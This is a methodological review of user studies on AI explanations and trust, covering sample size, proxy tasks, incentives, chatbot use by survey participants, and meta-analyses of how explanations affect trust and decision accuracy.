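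Trust and agreement both differed significantly among the versions (p = 0.0006 and p = 0.0003). After correction for three comparisons, only two differences between pairs remained significant. People trusted the fullest version more than the bare recommendation, and they agreed with the middle version, which had comments, more often than with the bare recommendation. The paper's most interesting claim is that people trusted the fullest version most but followed the middle one most. That claim depends on comparing those two versions, which didn't differ significantly on either measure after correction. The fullest version had 0.22 points more trust (95% interval about −0.04 to 0.48) and 12 percentage points less agreement (about 2 to 22 before correction, 0 to 24 after). Gao and colleagues call the pattern a hypothesis, which is fair.

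Gao and colleagues' interpretation is harder to accept. They suggest that detailed explanations made people scrutinise the AI more, and that the lower agreement may reflect better calibrated trust. Some of the written reasons fit this, because every response that expressed disagreement with the AI's reasoning, or uncertainty about it, came from people given the fullest explanations. But the AI's recommendation always matched what the project had actually decided, so by the study's own benchmark, everyone who overruled it was wrong. People made this mistake more often with the fullest explanations than with comments alone. Scrutiny might have helped if the AI had sometimes been wrong, and Gao and colleagues propose studying that case in future work.

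They also found a flaw in the code that shuffled the tasks, which paired some code changes with some versions too often. With only nine code changes, part of the difference between versions could come from the changes themselves. Seeing all three versions probably also increased the contrast, since a bare recommendation looks worse right after a full explanation. They excluded nobody, even though one participant finished the session in just over four minutes, compared with an average of 38.

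### What small studies can establish

Small samples are good at finding problems. If a problem affects 20% of users, the chance that at least one of 15 people runs into it is 1 − 0.8¹⁵, or 96%, though the chance falls to 54% for a problem that affects 5% of users. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, recommends 15 people as a practical minimum when manufacturers test whether people can use a device safely. Its guidance cites an experiment in which groups of 15 people found 97% of a program's known problems on average, and never less than 90%. The FDA adds that such testing is for finding and fixing problems, not measuring how common they are.

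The reverse inference is much weaker. If 15 people each get one piece of wrong advice and none of them follows it, the true rate of following it could still be 18%, because at that rate there is about a 5% chance (0.82¹⁵) that none of the 15 would. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* makes the same point about drugs, that finding no cases of harm doesn't show that a treatment is harmless. The usual shortcut for estimating this upper limit, dividing 3 by the number of people, would give 20% here, but it is meant for samples above 30.

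Interviews can uncover problems that no questionnaire asks about. In *Trust in Transparency*, Sunny interviewed seven people about a similar loan system. One asked, "Is the confidence level for the final result or the explanation?" One person's confusion is reason enough to relabel the number on the screen, but it takes more interviews to be fairly sure of having found most of the themes. In *Determining an Appropriate Sample Size for Qualitative Interviews*, Squire, Giombi and colleagues (2024) reviewed five health studies and found that 90% of the themes they coded had appeared after 15 to 23 interviews, while finding all of them took 30 to 67. Sunny says that new themes were still emerging after seven interviews, and that readers shouldn't generalise from these seven.

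Pilots show whether a study will work. Gao and colleagues piloted their study on five people, whose completion times ranged from under 5 minutes to 50. They concluded that some weren't reading carefully, so they made everyone in the main study give a reason for each decision. Sim (2019), in *Should treatment effects be estimated in pilot and feasibility studies?*, explains that a pilot can also provide a rough standard deviation for planning, but not the size of effect to look for. With 12 people, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 0.7 to 1.7 times the observed one. *Where is the Power in a Power Analysis?* (2025) objects to researchers who put "pilot" in a title and then forget about it when they discuss the findings. Sunny's paper does a little of this, since its discussion calls the results exploratory but its conclusion says that explanations "significantly enhance user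 trust".

A small sample can also detect a very large effect. A study with two groups of eight has 80% power to detect a true difference of about 1.5 standard deviations. A working chatbot and an absurdly bad one may differ by that much, but two decent explanations are unlikely to.

The case for a small sample is strongest when each person makes many decisions. Smith and Little (2018), in *Small is beautiful*, argue that recruiting more people doesn't make up for poor measurement or weak theory, and that researchers can treat each person as a separate replication of the experiment. Suppose eight people each judge 200 pieces of right advice and 200 of wrong advice. The gap between each person's two acceptance rates is then accurate to about 10 percentage points. If all eight accept right advice more often than wrong advice, the same is probably true of at least 69% of people like them (0.69⁸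 is about 0.05).

Brysbaert is much stricter, writing that underpowered studies "are unlikely to add much insight". The two positions are closer than they sound, because a study with eight people and 3,200 decisions can have plenty of power to detect effects within each person. Sunny's comparison of explanations lacks this advantage because each person saw only one kind.

### What they can't establish

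Small studies can't rank explanation types unless the differences are huge. Even if Sunny's four means were exactly right, a repeat with groups of the same size would put them in the same order only about half the time. If the true gap between the contextual and interactive explanations were 0.35 points, it would take about 50 people in each of those two groups to tell them apart reliably.

Comparing subgroups is even harder, because it means estimating an interaction. Gao and colleagues compared people by job, programming experience and experience with AI, and found no consistent pattern. They say this isn't evidence that none exists.

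That caution applies to every null result from a small sample. With 15 people in two groups, the 95% interval for a difference extends more than one standard deviation on either side of the estimate, so a finding of "no significant difference" is compatible with a large benefit or a large harm. Gao and colleagues' result for time is a milder example. Reviews took 166 seconds on average with the fullest explanations and 148 with comments alone. The difference wasn't significant, but the extra 18 seconds could still be real, and would matter to a team that does hundreds of reviews.

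### A checklist for readers

Some of these questions, especially those about sample size, multiple tests and independence, also appear in *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which covers how to report AI evaluations.

1. How many people were in each group? If the paper gives only a total, divide it by the number of groups, then by the number of subgroups that the researchers discuss.

2. Did the test count people or ratings? The degrees of freedom usually show it. In a comparison of four separate groups, F(3, 11) means 15 people, while F(3, 26) means that somebody counted 30 ratings.

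3. Does the power analysis match the main claim? For two separate groups, 16/d² people per group is a quick check. A calculation for average trust doesn't cover a claim about calibration.

4. How wide is the interval for the main difference? If the paper doesn't give one, use about 2 × standard deviation × √(2/n) in each direction, where n is the number per group. With groups of four, replace the 2 by 2.4.

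5. How many comparisons could the researchers have made, and did they choose this one in advance?

6. Was the AI ever wrong? If it was, look for separate results for right and wrong advice, or for better and worse systems. If it wasn't, the study can't detect over-reliance.

7. What exactly did people rate? Read the items, and check that people in every group could sensibly answer them.

8. Does each claim in the abstract have a number in the results? Look especially for words such as "engagement" and "calibrated".

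9. Do the methods, tables and appendix agree on the number of cases, the scale and the number of people?

10. If the researchers say that something made no difference, does the interval exclude every difference large enough to matter?

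## From the experiment to real use

Even if an experiment passes all of these checks, its result may not hold for other people, tasks or settings. Crowd workers, who do small online jobs for pay, may use a loan model's explanations well for half an hour, but a bank wants to know whether its loan officers will use them well next year. The confidence interval doesn't include the uncertainty about that, because it applies only to people and cases like those in the sample.

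### How broadly researchers generalise

Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, reviewed 220 explanation studies published between January 2012 and July 2022. In 88.2% of them, the researchers gave no reason for their sample size. In 68.2%, they drew at least one conclusion about users or people in general. Studies counted toward the second figure if they had even one broad sentence in the abstract, results, discussion or conclusion, even if the researchers were careful elsewhere.

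Peters and Carman found no evidence that studies with larger samples drew broader conclusions. Among the 126 purely quantitative studies, the correlation was 0.17 (95% interval −0.01 to 0.34, p = 0.061). Among only the peer-reviewed ones, it was 0.21 and significant (p = 0.027). The two correlations are similar, so there may well be a weak link. Even so, a large sample doesn't justify a broad conclusion if it contains the wrong people, as when a study of two thousand crowd workers is used to predict how radiologists would behave.

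The review covers studies from before ChatGPT, and later reviews counted different things. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 reliance experiments they reviewed used novices, with an average of 309 participants. Samples of that size are respectable, so recent work may be weaker in its choice of participants than in their number.

### Predicting the AI or making the decision

Some researchers use a proxy task, which stands in for the decision people would make in real use. Usually, participants predict what the AI will decide.

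*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared a proxy task with a real decision. Both tasks used photographs of meals and a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. In one experiment, participants predicted whether the AI would classify a meal as above a certain fat content. In the other, they judged the fat content themselves with the AI's advice. The explanations either listed the ingredients the AI had recognised or showed four meals it had classed as similar.

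People who predicted the AI's answer trusted and preferred the similar meals, while people who made the decision trusted and preferred the ingredient lists. The people making the decision still noticed the AI's mistakes better with the similar meals. A team that ran only the proxy task would have been wrong about which explanation people trust when deciding, but by luck would have picked the one that helped them catch mistakes. The task may not be the only cause of the reversal, because participants in the proxy task were given the true fat content.

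Asking people to predict the AI's verdict is still a fair test of whether they understand the system, but it doesn't reliably show whether they will make good decisions when using it, because the prediction task makes them study an explanation they might otherwise ignore.

### A fraud study repeated under working conditions

Even when real professionals do the real task, the details of the setup can change the result. In an earlier experiment, Jesus and colleagues had three professional fraud analysts judge online purchases, and concluded that explanations made the analysts more accurate. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues brought back the same analysts for an experiment more like their job (*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, 2022). The researchers cut the share of fraudulent purchases from an artificial 50% to the actual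 15% and let the analysts pass doubtful cases to a senior colleague.

The study measured lost revenue as well as accuracy. Because 15% of the purchases were fraudulent, approving everything would have been about 85% accurate, which is better than the analysts managed in any condition. The revenue measure counted a missed fraud as a loss of three times the purchase price. It counted a blocked genuine purchase as a loss of 0.8 times the price, based on a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing future business worth three times the price (0.5 + 0.1 × 3).

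| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Seconds per purchase | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase details only | 9.5% | 79 | 76.6% |
| Details and the AI's risk score | 8.9% | 51 | 82.2% |
| Score and a real explanation (three kinds) | 9.7% to 11.6% | 58 to 67 | 80.9% to 83.2% |
| Score and a placebo explanation (two kinds) | 9.0% to 9.7% | 56 to 62 | 81.2% to 82.7% |

The risk score made the analysts much faster. Real explanations slowed them down again, significantly for two of the three kinds, and didn't significantly reduce the revenue lost. Yet the analysts felt sure of 27% to 36% of their decisions with real explanations, compared with 24% with the score alone.

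Amarasinghe and colleagues conclude that seemingly small design choices can reverse a finding. But they changed several things at once, so they can't tell which one mattered, and the original benefit may have been a chance result. With only three analysts, they couldn't assign different people to different conditions. Everyone saw the details first, then the score, then the explanations, so practice may have affected the comparison. They also settled the cost weights at the end, after consulting the analysts. The study is a good reason to doubt the earlier benefit, but it doesn't prove that explanations are useless for detecting fraud.

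### Having something to lose

If trust requires vulnerability, participants need something at stake. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 papers in which crowd workers made decisions with an AI. Researchers mentioned a bonus in 52 of them, usually for good performance, and rarely explained how they had chosen the amount. Only 12 papers discussed what effect the payments might have had.

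The few direct tests have had mixed results. Kaur and colleagues cite one team that found that rewards affected over-reliance and another that found no effect of the amount at stake on trust. In the mushroom study described earlier, a larger penalty didn't significantly change how often people delegated. All of these studies involved small sums, so they can't show how people behave when a mistake could get them fired or harm a patient.

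Even with small payments, researchers can set penalties in proportion to the real costs of different mistakes. If a missed fraud costs nearly four times as much as a blocked sale, its penalty can be nearly four times as large. Participants have to know about these penalties, but only 5 of the 97 papers discussed how the researchers had communicated the payment scheme.

### When does an answer count as a mistake?

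Payment schemes also matter when researchers judge whether a decision was flawed. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that researchers can call a decision flawed only if a perfectly rational participant could have worked out the best one from the information provided. Participants need to know the possible answers, how the researchers will score them, and enough to judge how likely each outcome is, given the case and the AI's advice.

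Suppose a loan applicant has an 80% chance of repaying. If approving a bad loan is as harmful as refusing a good one, it is best to approve. If it is five times as harmful, approval is best only when the chance of repayment is above 5/6, or about 83%, so it is best to refuse. Unless the researchers state how harmful each mistake is, participants have to guess. A researcher who then calls a refusal under-reliance is applying a rule that participants never saw. Following the AI every time can also be the best policy when participants have no way to spot its mistakes, so accepting wrong advice isn't always a flaw.

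Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. In 39 of them, researchers drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only 10 of those gave participants enough information in at least one condition. Researchers paid everyone the same regardless of performance in 14 studies, and they judged answers by the same rule that determined participants' pay in only 7.

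Hullman and colleagues defend giving participants a scoring rule, even though real decisions seldom come with one and adding it could make an experiment less realistic. They argue that people have their own goals in real life but don't bring them into an experiment, so without a rule, participants guess what to aim for and guess differently. This is convincing for crowd workers. Professionals do know the consequences of their decisions at work, but their expectations can mislead them if the researchers have altered the cases. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that fraud analysts who are used to 15% fraud may do badly when half the purchases are fraudulent.

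If a study falls short of this standard and still uses random assignment, researchers can conclude that an explanation raised accuracy, but not that people without it were biased or careless.

### Crowd workers, professionals and simulated AI

The right participants are the people who will use the system. A broad sample of laypeople is close to ideal for a public chatbot, but not for a cancer classifier, where professionals may catch mistakes that laypeople can't see. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) excluded 18 papers because the participants lacked relevant knowledge.

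Laypeople also differ from one another. People with a technical background respond differently to explanations, but 70.4% of the lay-user studies that Peters and Carman reviewed gave no sign that the researchers had asked participants whether they had one.

A simulated AI gives answers that researchers wrote or selected in advance. Raees and Papangelis counted 7 experiments with simulated AIs among their 22. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues excluded 19 papers for using them, because real models and explanation methods have limits that a script may not have. For example, a real model may make most of its mistakes on one kind of patient, and a good explanation could help a doctor notice this. Participants can't find such a pattern if researchers scatter the simulated AI's mistakes at random.

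But simple online experiments with a scripted AI have advantages. Researchers can decide when the advice is wrong, show every group the same mistakes and change only the explanation. They can also recruit hundreds of participants and assign them at random, which Amarasinghe and colleagues couldn't do with three analysts. Cuskley and Sulik (2024), in *The Burden for High-Quality Online Data Collection Lies With Researchers*, add that online recruitment is quicker and reaches a more diverse group, though researchers have to check data quality themselves.

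These experiments are best at showing that an effect can occur and what causes it. If longer explanations make laypeople more confident in a scripted AI's wrong answers, a hospital has good reason to test for the same problem among its staff, though it doesn't yet know whether the problem will occur there or how large it will be. It makes sense to compare many explanations cheaply online first, then test the best one or two with professionals and the real system.

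### Participants who ask a chatbot

Online participants can now get help from a language model. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people about drones in the summer of 2025 and recorded when they copied and pasted text. In the basic version of the survey, they suspected 8% of participants on the recruitment platform Prolific and 83.7% on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) of using a language model. They couldn't confirm these suspicions, and because the Prolific figure comes from only 50 people, the rate of suspected use there could be anywhere from about 3% to 19%.

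Countermeasures against participants using AI had mixed results. When Xu and Malkin asked Prolific participants not to use AI, they detected no use, but a drop from 4 people in 50 to none could easily be chance. When they blocked copying and pasting on MTurk, suspected use fell but was still at least 27.5%, and 29.4% of participants gave poor answers, such as "yes" to an open question.

Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports lower figures from a 2026 preprint by Andrew Gordon and colleagues, who flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies and about 16% of 400 responses from MTurk. Prolific funded the work and hasn't given outside researchers access to its detector. These figures are probably lower than Xu and Malkin's partly because Gordon's team was concerned with AI agents that complete a survey alone, whereas Xu and Malkin looked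 for people who pasted in AI text. In *Reply to Westwood* (2026), Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, including Gordon, criticise other researchers for confusing the two.

*Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* (2026) shows on video that AI bots can complete three typical online experiments, but acknowledges that the earlier evidence of bots in its own data was insufficient.

Much of the evidence that study participants use chatbots concerns written answers, while explanation studies mostly collect clicks and ratings. The risk is greatest when the cases are hard. A participant who asks a chatbot about a difficult exam problem gets advice from a second AI, so the switch rate partly measures how often the two AIs agree. Researchers can log pasting and browser tab changes, and ask participants at the end whether they used AI, without making their pay depend on the answer.

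### Replacing participants with a model

Researchers could also use models to simulate the participants on purpose. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) suggests this as a cheaper form of evaluation. It is useful for finding unclear instructions or testing the analysis code, but there is little reason to think it can measure human trust.

Gordon's team had three chatbots take its survey, and the chatbots outperformed people on nearly all measures of quality. This is a drawback for an explanation study, because researchers want to know when people skim, misread a chart or accept a bad argument. A simulated participant that does none of this would make a confusing explanation look harmless.

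Simulated participants may also be too alike. In Xu and Malkin's survey, suspected AI answers were more similar to each other in meaning than other answers were (0.54 against 0.35, on a scale where identical meaning scores 1). These answers came from people using chatbots, not from purpose-built simulations, so the evidence is indirect. But if simulated participants are similarly alike, a thousand of them would give a precise estimate of how one model behaves, and the narrow confidence interval would not show how far that estimate is from the way people behave.

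### One session or months of use

Most explanation studies last under an hour, and Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have seldom studied how reliance develops over time. People may read an explanation carefully on the first day but scroll past it by the third week. The fraud analysts took 67 seconds per purchase with the first kind of explanation they saw, but 56 and 62 seconds with the two placebos at the end. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the analysts had learned to ignore explanations.

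Long use can also improve calibration, because loan officers eventually find out which borrowers default. The system may change too when its developers update it. A short study can't show which of these effects will be strongest.

Researchers who can't run a study for months can bring participants back after a few weeks, or compare the first and last cases in a long session. If they study a system in real use, they have to track people who stop using it. Otherwise, average trust may rise only because those who distrusted the system have left.

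### Wording the conclusion

Peters and Carman recommend stating who the results apply to and reporting them in the past tense. In a claim that explanations make people view errors as less incorrect, they would change "Explanations lead people" to "Explanations led participants". The past tense alone isn't enough. One of their own corrected examples changes only the verb and still refers to "human users".

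A conclusion is easier to judge if it names the participants, the task, the AI's accuracy, the comparison and the measure. Here are two examples from studies described above:

| Too broad | What the researchers tested |
|---|---|
| Explanations make people rely on AI more. | In one session with ten loan applications and an AI that was right 70% of the time, participants with a dashboard of explanations agreed with the AI in 86% of final decisions, compared with 74% for those who saw only its verdict. |
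| Explanations don't help experts. | Three fraud analysts who reviewed one retailer's purchases lost no significantly different share of revenue with explanations than with a risk score alone, and were slower with two of the three kinds. |

The longer versions belong in the abstract as well as the results, since many readers go no further. Researchers can still say where else they expect the result to hold, as long as they call it a prediction and give a reason. The loan researchers might predict that other laypeople would respond the same way, because the task needs no special training. They would also state that they haven't tested loan officers, who know more about credit and answer for their decisions.

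## What many studies together show about explanations and trust

A meta-analysis combines the results of existing experiments, which can help researchers learn whether explanations work beyond one task or one group of participants. It can turn many small studies into one precise average, but the average is only useful if the studies measured the same thing.

### How a meta-analysis pools studies

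Researchers first convert every result to a common unit, usually a correlation or a difference in standard deviations. They then average the results, giving more weight to the precise ones. The usual weight is 1 divided by the squared standard error, as in this invented example:

| People per group | Effect (d) | Standard error | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 10 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 50 |
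| 400 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 200 |

The weighted average is (10 × 0.60 + 50 × 0.20 + 200 × 0.05) / 260, or 0.10. A plain average would be 0.28.

This calculation assumes that all three studies estimate the same true effect. Explanation studies differ too much for that, so researchers usually fit a random-effects model, in which the true effects vary around an average with a standard deviation of τ. They add τ² to each squared standard error before calculating the weights. If τ is 0.2, the weights become about 7, 17 and 22, and the average rises to 0.19. The smallest study's share of the total weight rises from 4% to 16%.

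The statistic I² is the share of the variation between studies' results that sampling error doesn't explain. If it is high, the average may describe few of the studies.

In the example, the smallest study has the largest effect. This pattern can arise when journals publish small studies only if their results are statistically significant, since significant results from small samples tend to overestimate the effect. Researchers look for it with a funnel plot, which plots each effect against its standard error and should be roughly symmetrical. Egger's test checks for asymmetry. The plot can also be asymmetrical for reasons other than selective publication, for instance if small laboratory studies use more elaborate explanations than large online ones.

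### One average for several kinds of trust

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found an average correlation of about 0.2 between explainability and trust, which means explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. They give the correlation as both 0.196 and 0.194, and call it both moderate and weak. If every study had compared two equal groups, one with explanations and one without, the difference in trust would be about 0.4 standard deviations. On the five-point trust scale that Spillner and colleagues used, that would be a quarter of a point.

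It is hard to say what this average measures, because researchers used questionnaires in 60 of the studies and interviews or observation in the other 30. The questionnaires probably also differ a good deal, since *Cognitive Decision Intelligence Framework for Explainable AI Systems*, a review of 229 explanation studies, found little use of standardised scales.

Studies also differ in what they mean by "explainability." Some randomly assign people to see explanations, while others ask users how explainable a system seems. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* reports a survey of 342 AI users in South Korea. Those who rated AI as more explainable tended to say they understood it better, and those who said they understood it better tended to trust it more. The researchers rule out causal conclusions, and rightly, because the halo effect alone could produce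 these correlations.

Suppose a meta-analysis gave equal weight to 60 experiments with an average correlation of 0.04 and 30 surveys with an average of 0.50. The overall average would be 0.19, close to Atf and Lewis's figure, even though showing people explanations had almost no effect on their trust. This split is invented and may not resemble their 90 studies, but an average of 0.2 can't rule it out. A meta-analysis that includes both kinds of study should therefore report a separate average for each.

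Atf and Lewis also judged their funnel plot by eye, which is weak protection against publication bias.

### Pooled decisions

In the newest meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) used a much more uniform outcome measure, pooling the share of decisions that people got right. Haag excluded experiments in which people predicted the AI's answer instead of making the decision, and experiments in which the same person worked with several kinds of support. That left 33 studies from 27 articles.

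Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, so their results mostly concern older systems. They compared people working with an AI to people alone, and to whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. This table shows the main results of both meta-analyses, in standard deviations:

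| Meta-analysis | Comparison | Results pooled | Average effect (95% interval) | I² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haag | AI with explanations, against no AI | 38 | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) | 86% |
| Haag | AI with explanations, against AI alone | 68 | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) | 50% |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | People with AI, against people alone | 370 | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 94% |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | People with AI, against the better of the two | 370 | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | 98% |

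The second row isolates the effect of explanations. The benefit in the first row comes mostly from the advice, so a reader who saw only that row would give explanations too much credit.

Accuracy in He and colleagues' loan study had a standard deviation of 11 points, so an effect of 0.09 would be a gain of about 1 percentage point. Even the top of the interval would be a gain of less than 2 points, and the bank in the earlier example needed 3. But this is an average, and a particular explanation could do much better or worse. Haag's figures imply, very roughly, that the true effects in most settings lie between −0.35 and 0.5. In the loan study, that would range from a loss of about 4 points to a gain of about 6.

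When Haag removed the five most unusual results, I² fell from 50% to 15% while the average hardly changed. Haag infers that a few study conditions caused most of the spread. That may be true, but removing the most extreme results always makes the rest look more alike.

The average effect was also larger in studies with a higher risk of bias. It was 0.05 in studies with a low risk (95% interval −0.04 to 0.14), 0.11 in those with some concerns, and 0.28 in those with a high risk (0.11 to 0.45). Only four studies had a high risk, but leaving them out lowered the overall average to 0.07 and made it non-significant (p = 0.06). Egger's test showed no sign of publication bias (p = 0.52). Haag was fairly lenient and rated studies as low risk if their only fault was the lack of a published plan, so selective reporting may have inflated some of the low-risk results too.

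Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people did with an AI, and suggest that researchers may wish to give the subject less attention. Their evidence is too weak to support that suggestion. They mostly compared experiments that had explanations with other experiments that didn't, and these differ in many other ways. Haag's comparison is better because each study had its own group that got AI advice without an explanation.

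Vaccaro and colleagues found clear signs of publication bias in the comparison with people alone (p = 0.002), so the estimated benefit of 0.64 is probably too high. They found no sign of it in the comparison with whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (p = 0.44).

### Do trust and decisions come apart?

Across studies, explanations raise trust ratings by about 0.4 standard deviations on average and decision quality by about 0.09. This gap would be expected if explanations often raise trust ratings because people enjoy them or feel goodwill, or because trust questionnaires include questions about understanding.

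Some of that gap could come from noise, because random error makes a standardised effect look smaller. A trust score averages several similar questions, while an accuracy score may come from just ten yes-or-no decisions. Suppose the trust scores have a reliability of 0.9 and the accuracy scores 0.4. Dividing each effect by the square root of its score's reliability gives 0.42 for trust and 0.14 for accuracy, so trust would still have risen three times as much as accuracy.

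A more serious problem is that the two averages come from different sets of studies, and the 0.4 is right only if Atf and Lewis's correlations come from experiments. The divergence is plausible, and individual experiments described earlier show it. A proper test would pool only the experiments that measured both outcomes in the same people.

The figure for decisions may also overstate how much explanations help. When an AI is more accurate than its users, following it more often makes them more accurate, even if they get no better at judging its advice. Haag couldn't test whether the AI's accuracy affected the results, because too few studies reported it or it varied too little.

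### Explanations that persuade

Kim and colleagues' chatbot study provides some of the best evidence that explanations can persuade people whether or not the answer is right. The researchers first watched 16 people use ChatGPT and noticed that explanations, links to sources, and contradictions within an explanation affected whether people relied on it. In the main experiment, 308 participants each answered eight questions. They saw every combination of a right or wrong chatbot answer, with or without a written rationale, and with or without links. They never learned which answers were right.

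| What came with the chatbot's answer | Agreement when right | Agreement when wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Rationale | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 points |
| Rationale and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 points |

The gap in the first row is negative because the researchers picked questions that most people in a pilot study had answered incorrectly, so the chatbot's wrong answers often matched what participants already believed.

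The rationale improved the gap by 6.4 points, but the 95% interval is roughly −3 to 16, so this is not good evidence that it helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Participants' ratings suggest that it didn't, since their average score for how well the chatbot justified its answer was 5.52 out of 7 when it was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. A rationale also made them less curious. When answers had no links, adding a rationale reduced the share who wanted to ask a follow-up question about a wrong answer from 65% to 28%.

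Kim and colleagues generated these rationales by telling ChatGPT that an answer was correct, whether or not it was, and asking it to explain why. ChatGPT could make a plausible case for either answer, and a reader who didn't know the facts had little basis for judging a rationale except how well it read.

Links, by contrast, raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, widening the gap between the two by 16.2 points (roughly 6 to 26). But adding a rationale to the links brought agreement with wrong answers back up to 76.9%, nearly as high as with neither links nor a rationale.

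### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Defenders of explanations can reply that a persuasive paragraph is the wrong kind of explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues, and Fok and Weld, have argued that explanations help when they make the answer easier to check.

Suppose an AI is wrong 20% of the time, and catching a mistake saves ten minutes of work later. A check that always finds the mistake then saves two minutes on average (0.2 × 10). If checking takes five minutes, it makes sense to accept the advice unchecked. If an explanation cuts that to one minute, checking becomes worthwhile. A page reference for a quotation can make checking that quick, but a bar chart of loan factors usually can't, because knowing that the AI gave income a lot of weight doesn't tell a loan officer whether the applicant will repay.

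The results for links fit this argument. When there was no rationale, links added about 11 seconds to the time people spent on a question if the answer was right, but 30 seconds if it was wrong, which suggests that some people looked into the doubtful answers. If the whole 10-point drop in agreement with wrong answers came from the 28% of people who opened a wrong answer's sources, agreement among them must have fallen by about 36 points.

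Contradictions can make checking even easier, because people need only read the explanation. Three of the twelve rationales for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but also population figures of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which put the share at about half. Participants followed wrong answers less often when the rationale contradicted itself than when it was consistent or when there was no rationale. This evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from three questions and the researchers didn't assign the contradictions at random.

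When an explanation gives people nothing to check, urging them to be critical may just make them distrustful. In *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024), 234 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with the words that most influenced the AI highlighted. Some first practised on eight reviews, correcting the highlights and judging whether the AI's advice was right, and got feedback each time. Afterwards they relied on the AI less, but not more appropriately. The AI had been wrong on half of the practice reviews, which may have lowered their trust in it. The highlights also probably gave them little to check, since a highlighted word doesn't prove that a review is fake.

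This may be why the common categories of explanation predict so little. Haag found average effects of 0.11 for feature-based explanations, 0.07 for example-based ones and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but the differences weren't significant (p = 0.49). The intervals for the last two are wide, so the types may still differ. But a chart or an example might settle one question and be useless for another. Haag similarly argues that what matters is how well the presentation suits the task. Neither Haag nor Vaccaro and colleagues sorted studies by how much easier an explanation made checking, so their averages don't test this argument.

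### Explanations at the right moment

Another defence is that explanations help if people get them when needed. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), laypeople answered science questions and doctors diagnosed patients from their symptoms. Each person worked through 30 cases, deciding first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI. After each case they learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

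These ratings predicted people's next decisions. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

The researchers then showed an explanation supporting the advice only when trust was 4 or below. In another experiment, they showed reasons why the advice might be wrong only when trust was above 8. Each condition had 30 laypeople or 20 doctors. To measure inappropriate reliance, they added the rate of accepting wrong advice to the rate of rejecting right advice, counting only cases where the person initially disagreed with the advice. Showing supporting explanations when trust was low reduced inappropriate reliance by 9% to 38%, depending on the task, and showing reasons for doubt when trust was high reduced it by 19% to 36%. Showing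 supporting explanations every time worked less well and made the doctors' decisions worse.

The often-quoted 38% is thus the best result from one set of moments, and the improvement over all disagreements was smaller. Comparing only low-trust moments is also a problem because, if an explanation restores someone's trust, that person's later decisions drop out of the comparison, while similar people in the group without explanations stay in it. The remaining subsets may therefore differ, even though random assignment made the full groups alike at the start.

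Some of the benefit may also come from slowing people down. Participants who got a supporting explanation had to wait 15 seconds before deciding. In a separate test, a 10-second pause with no explanation reduced over-reliance when trust was high. A message that the AI was "thinking" didn't help when trust was low, so delay alone probably doesn't explain the whole benefit.

Srinivasan and Thomason report similar benefits with a real language model. But a working system would need a measure of how much its user trusts it, and they couldn't accurately predict moments of low and high trust from people's behaviour alone, so users would have to keep reporting their trust.

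### Which disagreements are real

Reviews that simply list study results find them mixed. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* covers 20 papers on explainability. Some found more trust and reliance, while others found slower work, more mental effort or no gain in trust. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* cites a review in which clinicians trusted an AI more when explanations were clear and relevant, but not when they were confusing or poorly matched to the task.

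Results conflict partly because studies use different measures and designs. Haag's two averages, 0.52 and 0.09, describe the same kind of support and differ only in the comparison group. A study that reports higher trust and another that finds no better decisions may both be right. Results also depend on the AI's accuracy, as the break-even point for Kim and colleagues' rationales showed.

A difference is more likely to be real if it appears within one experiment that uses the same measure throughout. The difference between rationales and links meets this standard, because the same people answered the same kind of questions with each. Differences between tasks can come close to meeting it. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which the interface, the source of participants and the AI's accuracy of 73% were the same for each task. On fake hotel reviews,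 people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, less than the 73% they would have scored by always following it. On pictures of birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either people or the AI did alone. No wording of an explanation is likely to remove that difference between the tasks, because people knew things about birds that the AI didn't.

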